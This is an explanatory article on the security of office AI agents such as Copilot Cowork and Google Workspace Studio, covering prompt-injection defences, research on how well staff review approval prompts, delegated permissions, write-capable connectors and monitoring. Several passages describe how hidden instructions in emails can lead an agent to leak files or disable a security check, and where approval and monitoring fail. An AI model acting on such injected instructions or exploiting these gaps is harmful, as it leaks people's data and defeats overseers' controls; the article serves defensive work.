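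Newer models appear to be improving. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection test by the outside security company Gray Swan, although its overall resistance to attacks on agents was broadly comparable to earlier models. Anthropic also found Sonnet 5 more robust than Sonnet 4.6. The office product Cowork includes Sonnet 4.6 among its models, so its users may not yet have the protection described in the latest system card.

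None of these tests reproduces an accounts department's mailbox. A real attacker often can't see how the agent responded, so improving a message is harder than in a laboratory. But sending email costs almost nothing, and an attack that worked only 0.41% of the time would still succeed about 41 times if sent to 10,000 firms.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Other defences are designed to limit the damage when an attack does deceive the model. David C recommends relying on fixed rules in ordinary software, which behave the same way however persuasive an email is.

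One approach is to separate planning from reading. David C points to 2025 work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich. In designs of this kind, one model plans the job from the user's request alone, while another reads the outside text but can't use any tools. A customer's email could then supply a payment date, even a false one, but it couldn't add a step such as forwarding the payroll file. The approach suits predictable jobs better than a request to "deal with my inbox", where the emails determine what needs doing.

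A simpler rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent reading an email from Harlow Ltd could look up Harlow's invoices but not another customer's. This would prevent many leaks, but it requires software that tracks who wrote each piece of text and what that person may see. Most office agents instead keep the clerk's permissions throughout.

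Vendors can also block the routes through which data could leak. Willison collected dozens of cases in which researchers had shown that an AI product could leak data, and found that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route. This protects users even if the model still follows the attacker's instructions. But a vendor has to find every route, and new functions keep adding more. AIAIAI.FYI notes that one of Copilot's documented restrictions on outgoing traffic failed in the ReLeak research.

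An agent that chases invoices has to email people outside the firm, so the firm can't remove every way for it to send data out. The firm could limit it to addresses already in the customer ledger, as long as the agent can't add new ones. That would stop it from sending files to an unknown address, but a dishonest customer on the list might still obtain another customer's statement.

Reducing an agent's access limits the data it can leak. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises firms to consider the "effective blast radius", meaning the harm that remains possible with their controls in place. If the agent can open only the sales ledger and one mailbox, an instruction hidden in an email can't make it reveal payroll records. The guide adds that once an agent has read sensitive data, the data may leak by another permitted route even if sending requires approval.

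Limits work best when they are built into the system they protect. A payment system that requires a second signature for transfers above €1,000 will block a €50,000 payment without one, even if the agent treats the payment as routine. Such a limit also catches accidental errors.

Monitoring may reveal an attack before it succeeds. Attackers often need several attempts, so David C suggests recording what the agent tries to do and investigating failed requests to other programs. Someone other than the clerk would have to examine those records.

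### Is the remaining risk acceptable?

David C thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fully solve prompt injection the way they solved SQL injection. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. He fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection, when websites widely adopted databases before protecting them. Those attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults.

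Vendors broadly accept that language models are vulnerable to prompt injection. Meta calls it "a fundamental, unsolved weakness", and OpenAI describes instructions to the model as a weak defence on their own. But they argue that several layers of protection can make the risk manageable. In OpenAI's example, a programming agent reads a malicious instruction to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. The agent may waste time or propose a harmful change, but other controls stop the change before it reaches customers.

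OpenAI also argues, reasonably, against excessive caution, because employees who find the approved tools too restrictive and turn to unsupervised ones may get the same weakness with fewer protections.

The layers help less if they tend to miss the same attacks. Three layers that each stop 90% of attacks would let through only one in a thousand if their failures were independent. But an attacker looks for a message that gets past all three, and a trained model and an AI classifier may well miss the same wording. With a fixed list of permitted recipients, no wording can make it accept a new address. The list's software may have bugs, but the vendor can fix them once someone finds them.

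The vendors' case is therefore convincing for an agent with firm limits on where it can send data and what it can change, but much weaker for one protected mainly by a model that usually detects attacks. A firm could sensibly let an agent read customers' emails and draft replies, but not change a supplier's bank details without an independent check.

The advice in OpenAI's guide for heads of security includes keeping an inventory of agents, testing them with malicious content and rehearsing the response to an incident. A small firm may have nobody to do this. Its protection depends mostly on the vendor's default settings, which were part of the problem with EchoLeak.

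## Approval prompts, and whether staff can judge them

The approval prompt is the default setting in Copilot Cowork that protects a small firm most directly. In its application card, Microsoft calls approval Cowork's "primary safety mechanism" and says it ensures that "no irreversible action is taken without explicit human consent". But people can approve an email without reading it, or read it and miss a mistake. Researchers have begun to measure how often this happens, mostly by testing programmers.

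### Approving an action in Cowork

The application card lists sending emails, posting messages, scheduling meetings and modifying files as sensitive actions that need approval. The agent can search a mailbox or read a ledger without a prompt, although Microsoft's overview promises that users approve each action. A bad search can cause errors that no preview reveals. For example, if the agent selects invoices by issue date instead of due date, the clerk sees forty well-written reminders, each of which looks fine on its own.

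Before taking a sensitive action, the agent stops and opens a dialog. According to Microsoft's user guide, the dialog previews the content of some actions, such as an email, a Teams message or a meeting, and summarises others. Rules for handling incoming mail get a more detailed card, which is sensible because a forwarding rule can leak messages for months. Medium- and high-risk actions also carry a risk label. The user then has four choices.

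| Choice | What it does | In the invoice job |
|---|---|---|
| Action button, such as "Send" | Allows this action once | One reminder goes out |
| "Don't ask again" | Allows the action and skips prompts for similar ones in the same conversation | The remaining reminders go out without a preview |
| "Approve All" | Allows every action that is waiting | All the waiting reminders go out together |
| "Cancel" | Skips the action and continues with the rest of the request | The reminder stays unsent, but the agent may still propose a ledger note about it |

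"Don't ask again" covers emails the agent hasn't written yet, so the clerk can't read them before consenting. Microsoft limits this risk by ending the permission when the conversation ends, and a side panel lists the active permissions. The expiry does little for the invoice job, because all forty reminders are part of one conversation.

Users can also pause the agent. A soft pause lets it finish the current step, while a hard pause stops it immediately. Neither can recall an email that has already been sent. Someone who sets up a recurring task can choose "Activate and run now" to watch the first run and approve its actions.

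Users can edit an email in Google's preview card, but Microsoft's guide doesn't list editing as a choice, so a clerk who spots a wrong amount would have to cancel and give the agent a new instruction. People may let a small error pass if correcting it takes longer than accepting it. In one of the small studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, four of the twelve participants wanted an option besides accepting or rejecting the agent's proposal. Google's card meets that need better, but neither company has published figures on how many errors its users catch.

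### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it. A clerk with this bias might read the first reminder of the day closely and still believe the balance it quotes, with the correct balance open in another window. Approval fatigue is the tendency to accept prompts without reading them after seeing many harmless ones, so a clerk who would have caught an error on the first reminder might miss it on the thirtieth. Showing fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but it won't help someone who reads every word and still trusts the agent too much.

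Both problems are older than AI agents. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, trace the concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". She argued that automating routine work leaves people to supervise the automation but takes away the experience they need to step in when it fails. Later research found that people monitor a system less closely when it is reliable. Studies of security warnings reviewed in *Let the Agent Do It?* found that people can pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly. Android users also paid limited attention to permission requests and had limited understanding of them.

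### What people catch when they supervise an agent

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) found strong signs of automation bias in an experiment with only six tasks, probably too few to cause much fatigue. The analysis covered 248 people, recruited online, who supervised an assistant in simulated errands such as exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some could edit the assistant's plan, some could correct each step, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the six plans were flawed. One put two currency transactions into a single step, so the assistant would carry out only one of them.

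All participants said whether they trusted each plan. Among the 127 who could not edit the plans, an average of 87% trusted the good plans and 87% trusted the flawed ones.

Being able to intervene didn't help much either. The assistant completed 54% of tasks correctly when participants could do nothing, 56% when they could change both the plan and the steps, and 47% when they could edit only the plan. Editing slightly improved the flawed currency plan but made all three good plans worse on average. Participants helped more with a trip to Japan, where the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting them correct individual steps raised the success rate from about 6% to 23%. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model, so its error rate is a poor guide to current products. People's trust in plausible plans is less likely to have changed, since newer models write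 more convincing ones.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a group much closer to office staff, because the study excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Of the agent's eighteen actions, eleven were necessary and seven went beyond the request, for example by reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

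The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94% of the necessary ones. They spent about eight seconds on each action. They judged some unrequested actions more strictly than others. Only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling, while 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since many people would welcome that call. The study therefore measured whether people held the agent to its instructions, which is a stricter test than whether they prevented harm.

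Expertise made a large difference in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, who gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with an agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. Beginners fixed 17% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact rates are uncertain. When participants missed a defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They spent about six minutes on a task when they missed the defect, compared with eleven minutes when they found it.

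Technology workers also miss errors outside programming. In the first study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, twelve employees of a large technology firm asked a web agent whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

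Supervision worked better in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which studied web pages designed to manipulate users, for example through hidden terms or unfavourable defaults. In 14 of the 16 tasks, the 22 participants were less likely to fall for these tricks when supervising an agent. They often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, which is crude supervision but suits a clerk because it requires no technical diagnosis. However, participants concentrated on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page. Eight switched between the agent's written plan and the live browser, and often missed actions because the screen changed too fast.

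### How programmers use approval prompts

Anthropic has published figures on how often people accept approval prompts in everyday work. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the acceptance rate at 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put it at 97%. Both figures come from Claude Code, so they mostly describe programmers.

A high approval rate can be consistent with careful review, because if 97% of the proposed actions are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. To find out whether people notice the harmful ones, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced the text of one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The invoice job could pass 50 prompts in one sitting,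 because its forty reminders and forty ledger notes may need eighty approvals.

The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, since they weren't risking their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer. But Anthropic's engineers had conceded in the earlier article that the reviewer was "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

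Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions in the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that prompts defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Users also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, as summarised in jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time. Among those with at least 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic cautions that some of the increase in auto-approval may reflect people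 adjusting the default settings to suit them.

Experienced programmers seem to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong, instead of approving each step. This can be a reasonable way to supervise, but it depends on understanding what the agent is doing. A clerk who does the same but can't read the agent's log loses the check that prompts provide and gains little oversight from watching.

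Practice with agents may not be enough to make someone good at supervising them. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with agents and the ability to fix hidden defects. In the study by He and colleagues, people with more experience of automated assistants were slightly worse at judging whether a task had gone right.

### Thirty wrong proposals a day

Suppose a company has 300 staff, each of whom receives 20 approval prompts a day, and 0.5% of the proposed actions are wrong:

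300 × 20 = 6,000 prompts a day

6,000 × 0.005 = 30 wrong proposals a day

If staff catch 70% of them, 9 still go through each day, or nearly 2,000 in a year of 220 working days. The next table replaces the assumed 70% with rates from the experiments. The tasks in those experiments were very different from office work and from each other, so the table isn't a forecast.

| Who supervised | What they had to catch | Share caught | Of 30 wrong proposals, how many would go through |
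|---|---|---|---|
| 34 people outside the software industry (Yan) | Actions beyond the request | 60% | 12 |
| 7 advanced programmers (Dissanayake and colleagues) | Hidden defects in code | 57% | 13 |
| 23 intermediate programmers (same study) | Hidden defects in code | 39% | 18 |
| 6 beginner programmers (same study) | Hidden defects in code | 17% | 25 |
| 1,053 paid testers (Anthropic) | One dangerous command | 14% | 26 |
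| 127 online participants (He and colleagues) | Flawed plans | 13% | 26 |

The two tests differed too much for the top row to show that people outside the software industry supervise better than programmers. Yan's participants read short descriptions in plain English, and more than a third of the actions they saw were out of bounds. Anthropic's testers faced a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to office conditions. In the example, each employee would see one wrong proposal in 200, or about one every ten working days, and a habit of clicking "Send" would cause no trouble the rest of the time.

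Checking also takes time. At half a minute per prompt, the company would spend 50 hours a day on approvals and catch 21 errors, or nearly two and a half hours per error. Repairing a wrong reminder took two hours in the earlier example, so prompting for everything would take more time than it saved. At the eight seconds per prompt that Yan's participants took, approvals would use about 13 hours a day and save much more than that, if staff still caught as many errors.

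The severity of the errors that get through matters more than their number. A firm could tolerate nine meetings booked at awkward times, but sending one customer's bank details to a stranger would be far more serious.

### What a clerk can judge

Most of these experiments asked people to judge things outside their own job, so the discouraging results may apply less to the clerk, who would be judging payment reminders. The clerk may know things an engineer could not learn from the agent's log, such as which of two similarly named companies owes the money, or that "final notice" would insult a customer of twenty years.

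The results on expertise support the reply. Programming skill helped people find defects in code, while experience with agents did not. If subject knowledge is what matters, an accounts clerk should judge reminders better than a programmer would. None of these experiments tested clerks on work involving their own customers, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

Claude Code users also scrutinise plans much more than individual actions. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. A plan describes what the agent intends to achieve, which users can compare with what they want. Users probably reject some plans because they have changed their minds, not because the plan contains an error.

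The clerk's knowledge helps only with what the prompt shows. A preview of an email may show the recipient, the tone and the amount, but not that the search missed six customers, that a hidden sheet in the attached workbook lists everyone's balances, or that the agent added a recipient because of an instruction in somebody else's email. The clerk might notice the extra recipient if the address is unfamiliar, but would have to open the workbook and know where to look to find the hidden sheet.

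Good writing can make the remaining errors harder to catch. A clerk may approve a polite reminder that gives last month's balance instead of the current one, because the clerk is best at checking tone. In the second study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, participants similarly often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

### Fewer prompts

Prompting only for important actions should leave people more attention for each one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Because the sample includes only problems, it doesn't show how often auto-approval causes them, but it does suggest that too many prompts can lead users to turn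 them off.

But removing prompts also removes chances to catch errors. Suppose the company with 300 staff keeps only the riskiest 4 of each person's 20 daily prompts, and the remaining prompts include 24 of the 30 wrong proposals. Reading time falls from 50 hours to 10. If staff still catch 70% of the errors they see, they miss about 7 of the 24. Adding the 6 that nobody sees, about 13 errors go through instead of 9. Staff would have to catch 87.5% of the errors they see to keep the total at 9. The change is worthwhile even so if the 6 unseen errors are easy to undo, such as an email in the wrong folder.

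Fewer prompts may not make people more careful, either. In another group in Yan's study, 35 participants set their own rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 11. Yet they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed each action individually. Even counting the actions their "never" rules blocked, they stopped only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the other group.

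The participants who set rules chose "ask" for 81% of them, which postponed most decisions until the agent was already at work. Setting the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study can't confirm this. Participants in every group reported feeling highly in control, so a firm can't judge whether the prompts work by how in control its staff feel. The session took about eleven minutes, too short to show how fewer prompts would affect someone tired of them after months of use.

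### Describing the consequences

A prompt should describe what will change, in words the reader uses at work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counted 31 reports of prompts that were uninformative because they showed a command instead of its effect on the user's files. Even experts can't judge a short command that runs a long script. Yan's descriptions named the data, recipient or amount involved, and put technical tool names behind an information icon.

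Cowork's email previews already do much of this. Its summaries of other actions matter more, because a summary like "Update 40 records" is accurate but useless to a clerk. "Mark 40 invoices as disputed, which stops all reminders to these customers" would let the clerk see that something was wrong.

A prompt can also state what the agent assumed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* compared three ways of summarising an agent's work for people who had to decide whether its answer was right. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a text summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The list took the longest to review. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the displays.

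The researchers then built the list into the redesigned display mentioned earlier. When people missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, against 3.6 with the ordinary display, while overall accuracy was not meaningfully better, at 77% against 73%. The display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent assessed as met, which may have encouraged false confidence. A plain statement such as "I counted invoices as overdue from the issue date" would probably be safer than a tick beside "Overdue invoices found", because the clerk can disagree with the statement.

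### Reviewing plans and batches

Approval prompts appear after the agent has made nearly all its decisions. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers also set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it live and reviewed the results. A clerk can set limits and plan the work in ordinary language, for example by telling the agent to leave out disputed invoices and asking to see the list of customers before it writes anything.

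Participants in the study by He and colleagues trusted flawed plans and damaged good ones, which is a reason not to rely on plan review alone. Those plans contained numbered sub-steps that had to follow strict formatting rules. A plan for the clerk should instead consist of decisions that belong to the clerk's job, such as which customers to contact, how to define "overdue" and what to do about partial payments.

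A clerk can check forty payment reminders more easily in a single table than in forty separate prompts. The table could list each customer, the amount, the due date and the last payment, with unusual cases at the top. The clerk could see at once that one balance is ten times larger than the rest, or that the table has thirty-four rows when there should be forty. Individual prompts can't reveal a missing customer, because they appear only for reminders the agent is about to send.

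"Approve All" saves the same number of clicks, but Microsoft's guide describes it only as releasing all the waiting requests, not as showing them together for comparison. A careless click also does more harm when it approves a whole batch. The clerk should therefore also open a few of the emails, which would reveal an error in the template.

The best time for this check is before the agent drafts the emails, when the list is still easy to correct. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end. But people might prefer confirmations during a task even if these don't help them catch more errors.

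### Undo and visible warnings

Actions that staff can easily reverse don't need a prompt if the product records them clearly and keeps the earlier version. An email to a customer still needs one, because it can't be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing users more clearly whether they can reverse an action. For a clerk, "You can't take this back once it's sent" would be more useful than "medium risk", which gives no reason for caution.

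Software can also point to specific evidence of an error. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants readily identified faulty code when a check failed visibly. An accounting system could similarly compare each reminder with recent payments and add a warning such as "Harlow Ltd paid €2,400 yesterday". However, staff may treat the absence of a warning as proof that nothing is wrong. Participants in the experiment missed most of the defects that passed the automatic checks, even though the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions.

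The extra alertness after a warning may also fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a trouble-free task came between the failure and the hidden defect. These samples are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty.

Feedback might have a more lasting effect. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. Some of that improvement may have come from practice. A firm could try the same thing by checking a sample of sent reminders each month and showing staff the errors they had approved. But in a small firm, the only person who knows the customers well enough to check the sample may be the clerk who approved the reminders.

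## Permissions and administrators' controls

When a clerk approves an action they shouldn't have, the damage depends largely on what the agent can access. An administrator sets most of that access in advance, and those limits still apply when the clerk is tired or in a hurry.

### Two ways to give an agent access

Copilot Cowork uses delegated permissions, so it works through the employee's account. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*, it "inherits your permissions" and can't open a file or email that its user can't open. The alternative is an agent identity, a separate account for the agent with its own permissions and its own entries in the logs.

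Suppose the clerk types, "Send Harlow Ltd its March statement and note it in the ledger." The clerk has already signed in to the accounting system through a connector. *Copilot Cowork Governance* (Heil, 2026) explains that this sign-in stays valid across conversations until the user or an administrator revokes it. Under delegated permissions, the agent opens the ledger as the clerk, emails the statement and adds the note. The job needs only Harlow's account, but the agent could also open every other customer's account and any shared folder the clerk can open.

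To set up an agent identity, an administrator creates an account, such as "Invoice agent", and lets it read statements, send email from the accounts mailbox and add ledger notes. The clerk's request works as before. But if an instruction hidden in an email leads the agent to look for the payroll file, the agent can't open it, even if the clerk can.

| | Delegated permissions | Agent identity |
|---|---|---|
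| What the agent can reach | Everything the clerk's account can reach | What the administrator has granted |
| What the ledger's log records | The clerk's name, perhaps with no sign that an agent made the entry | The agent's name, and ideally the name of whoever asked |
| What happens when the clerk leaves | The agent loses access once the firm closes the clerk's accounts | The agent can keep working until somebody stops it |

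If the logs don't distinguish an agent's actions from the clerk's, a firm that finds a wrong entry six months later may not be able to tell which of them made it. It then won't know whether to retrain the clerk or reconfigure the agent.

An employee's departure can cause problems whether agents run under that person's account or have their own identities. Law (2026), in *Is Google Workspace Studio's Rollout Already Ahead of Your Governance Policy?*, quotes the analyst Keith Kirkpatrick on a worker who "sets up dozens of agents and then abruptly leaves the company". Google's Workspace Studio allows each person up to 100 automated flows. Flows that depend on the worker's account may stop when the firm closes it, and the firm might not notice until customers stop receiving reminders. Agents with their own identities may keep running with nobody responsible for them. Microsoft recommends giving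 each agent a human sponsor and removing the agent's access when it is no longer needed.

Giving an agent its own identity can also expose confidential information. If the agent can read every personnel file and everyone in the office can use it, a junior employee could learn things from it that they aren't allowed to look up themselves. The administrator therefore has to control who can use the agent as well as what it can open. Microsoft's newest controls include one that stops an agent from having more authority than the person it works for, according to Riley (2026) in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*.

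Google has combined the two approaches. Flows created since August 2026 run under their owner's identity, but with only the privileges they need and with their own identifiers in the logs. By default, Google attributes a flow's actions to the flow and shows the owner's name beside it. Older flows don't yet have these protections. The approach suits flows because their steps are known in advance. It would be harder to apply to Cowork, which chooses its steps as it works, so the folders it will need may not be clear at the start.

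### "It can only see what you can see"

Vendors often answer worries about access by pointing out that the agent has no more rights than its user. A clerk can't use Cowork to open the directors' private mailbox, for example. But this protection is limited because few firms know exactly what their staff can open.

Oversharing means that files are open to more employees than their owners intended. A manager might share a salary spreadsheet with "anyone in the company" so that one colleague can open it, then forget to change the setting. The file may go unnoticed for years because nobody knows where to look. If a clerk then asks an agent what the firm spends on warehouse staff, the agent may find the spreadsheet and list everyone's pay in its answer.

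Most measurements of oversharing come from companies that sell tools to fix it. Varonis, one such company, examined data from 1,000 organisations for its *State of Data Security Report* (2025) and found sensitive data exposed to AI tools in 99% of them. A few exposed files are enough for an organisation to be counted, so the figure shows that the problem is common but not how bad it usually is. An earlier Varonis report, *The Great SaaS Data Exposure* (2022), gives a better idea of the extent, finding that about a tenth of the average company's cloud data was open to every employee.

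In a firm with 200,000 files, a tenth would be 20,000. An employee who opens 30 files a day opens at most 6,600 in a year of 220 working days, and most of those will be repeats. An agent can search all 20,000 every time somebody asks a question. The permissions haven't changed, but the firm can no longer rely on the files being hard to find.

A similar problem arises with changing and deleting data. In an example from Xcelcor's *Copilot can now edit and delete data in your other apps* (2026), a bookkeeper's Copilot can do whatever the bookkeeper can do in the accounting program QuickBooks. Many firms give staff broad rights because they trust them and because deleting a thousand records by hand would take all day. An agent with the same rights could delete them much faster.

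### The confidential-email fault

Firms that want tighter limits can label an email as confidential and set a rule that keeps Copilot from processing it. In early 2026 this protection failed for emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, which Copilot Chat summarised despite the label and the rule. The problem came to light on 21 January. Microsoft blamed a code error and began releasing a fix in early February, as BleepingComputer reported that month.

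Microsoft said the fault had not given anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see. The emails were in the user's own folders, which limits the harm considerably. But these firms had set the rule because ordinary permissions weren't enough. For example, a lawyer may have promised a client to keep certain correspondence out of AI tools, or a summary of a draft redundancy plan might end up in a document the whole department can read.

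The administrators had done nothing wrong and had no obvious way to notice that a rule they had set was not working. A firm could test for this by putting a harmless labelled email in each folder and regularly asking Copilot about these emails.

### Who gets the agent

Cowork's defaults became stricter after the preview, which was switched on by default for eligible organisations. The finished product requires a Copilot licence and usage-based billing, which an administrator has to set up, according to itelio's copy of Microsoft's notice, *Copilot Cowork generally available today*.

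This means spending policies control who can use Cowork, so an administrator who sets a tiny budget to block access would grant it instead. Heil gives an example from Microsoft's documentation in which a one-credit limit for the whole organisation gives every employee access, even if another policy was meant to restrict Cowork to a pilot group. Spending policies also extend to new services by default. Microsoft's *Managing AI experiences enabled by usage-based billing* lists hard caps among the controls, but Heil notes that the system checks credit limits with a delay, so users can still start tasks after reaching theirs.

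Administrators can also turn off individual AI models and decide whether Cowork may use the employee's web browser, according to Microsoft's administrator guide. Browser use was off by default when Microsoft released Cowork in June. If a firm turns it on, Cowork must follow the firm's existing lists of permitted and blocked sites.

Administrators have less control over plugins, which add skills and connectors to Cowork. Publishing a plugin to the whole organisation requires an administrator's approval, but an employee can upload one and share it with chosen colleagues. Heil reports that no single setting turns this sharing off. An administrator can block a plugin afterwards, but conversations already using it continue until they finish.

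Google's defaults are more open. According to Google's *Control access to Gemini Enterprise agents*, employees can use these agents unless an administrator blocks them, and the agents can request access to any Workspace data. In March 2026 Google extended Workspace Studio to its business customers, whose employees could then build agents without IT approval. Law warned that Workspace Studio's original settings were not designed with corporate security in mind, although Google has since added the controls for flows.

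In May 2026 Google also introduced its AI control center, which gathers settings for AI features and agents in one place. Google's *Securely manage AI and agent access to Workspace data* (2026) describes four parts, covering who uses AI, the security of each AI product, basic protections such as labels and sharing rules, and privacy commitments. Much of the center brings together or links to controls that exist elsewhere, but it is still useful because it helps administrators find them, and the sharing rules address oversharing directly.

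### Connectors that write and delete

In April 2026, according to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot's federated connectors, which fetch live data from another company's service, could search and read but not write. On 9 November, after a gradual rollout that began in October, Microsoft's *Turn Copilot insights into action with connector write capabilities* (2026) announced that the connectors, used from either Copilot Chat or Cowork, could also create, update and delete information. In one of its examples, approved rows in an Excel workbook become records in an accounting system.

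Microsoft lists several hundred services, including the accounting programs QuickBooks and Xero, and each connector's publisher decides whether it can write data. Administrators can't turn off writing while leaving reading on, because the writing and deleting tools "are part of the connector and aren't enabled separately", according to Microsoft's documentation as quoted in KBY Technologies' *Copilot Federated Connectors Write and Delete Data*. If a firm connected its accounting system so that staff could look up balances, Copilot may now be able to change them.

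Administrators can disable a connector, restrict it to certain employees, or block all connectors from outside publishers. Xcelcor concludes that they can only turn each connector on or off, but KBY Technologies also lists a page for blocking individual tools, so an administrator may be able to block "delete customer" while keeping "find invoice". To do that, they need to know which tools exist, and Microsoft still marks the list of each connector's tools as "Coming soon". Where the list is available, it shows only the tools open to the account the administrator signs in with.

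The accounting system's own permissions are a firmer control. If the clerk's account can't delete customers, neither can an agent using that account, whatever anybody clicks in Copilot. Heil considers these permissions the most important control over connectors that write. But the clerk then can't delete a duplicate customer by hand either and has to ask somebody else. If the agent had its own identity, the firm could deny it the right to delete customers without taking that right away from the clerk.

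### Auto-approval

Auto-approval is a setting that lets an agent take some or all actions without prompting the user for approval. By default, connector tools that read data run this way, while those that write or delete data need the user's approval first. The user can allow an action once, for the rest of the conversation, or always.

"Always allow" lasts until the user changes it or the publisher changes the tool, whereas the "Don't ask again" option for emails and Teams messages lasts only until the conversation ends. A clerk's permission for an agent to delete ledger entries could therefore outlast their permission for it to message a colleague, which is hard to justify because deleting entries could do more harm.

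Xcelcor points out that Microsoft's release note promises "explicit user confirmation" for each action, while Microsoft's documentation shows users how to turn it off. Heil found no documented setting that lets an administrator require approval or remove "Always allow". KBY Technologies accepts that asking first is a sensible default but objects that users control this safeguard.

A permission that never expires also accumulates. Suppose each of 20 employees has a 5% chance every month of choosing "Always allow" for a delete tool, and nobody changes it back. After a year, about nine of them would have done so:

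20 × (1 − 0.95^12) = 9.2

These figures are invented, and some of the choices might be reasonable. A tool that adds comments to support tickets can do little harm, and asking for approval of every comment would waste time. But a tool called "update record" might change a customer's phone number and bank details, and "Always allow" would permit both changes.

Google gives administrators more control over flows. They can require a person to confirm any step that shares data outside the organisation, and they can disable certain kinds of step. Staff can't turn off the confirmation request, though they may approve it without reading it.

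### Data-loss rules and sandboxes

Data-loss rules block or flag information according to what it contains or how staff have labelled it. In Cowork, Microsoft's rules cover typed requests, labelled files, web searches and emails sent since the start of 2025. Heil notes that they can't scan the contents of a file uploaded directly into a request. If the clerk drags a payroll workbook from the desktop into the conversation, a rule about payroll data may not catch it.

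Google's rules can stop a flow or require a person to review it, depending on where the data came from and who will see the result. This is more precise than a ban on sensitive words, which could block something harmless, such as a statement with bank details going to the customer it belongs to.

Rules based on labels protect only the files that somebody has labelled. Varonis found in its 2025 report that only one company in ten had labelled its files. The other nine could turn on such a rule and see it listed as active, even though it protected almost nothing.

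A sandbox confines an agent to a closed part of a computer, with limited access to files and the network. This matters most for agents that run on employees' own machines, and less for Cowork, which runs in Microsoft's cloud. Riley describes a Microsoft sandbox in which the monitoring runs outside the container, so a hijacked agent can't switch the monitoring off. But a sandbox won't stop an agent from emailing the wrong customer if the firm has given it a way to send email.

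### Logs and risk scores

Microsoft's audit log records what Cowork does, including its browser tasks and any plugins that employees add or share. When a flow sends an email or edits a file, Google's log entry includes the flow's identifier and its owner's details. An administrator can go straight from that entry to a page for suspending the flow or withdrawing its access to Drive. Logs help administrators find out more quickly what went wrong, but they can only prevent problems if somebody reads them.

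Agent 365, Microsoft's monitoring service, is meant to reduce the need for such reading. Microsoft (2026) reported at its Ignite conference that customers had registered more than 50 million agents since the launch in May. The service uses several older security products. According to Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI for your Frontier Transformation* (2026), one assesses whether an attacker has compromised an agent, another checks the agent's sign-ins, and a third looks for risky handling of data.

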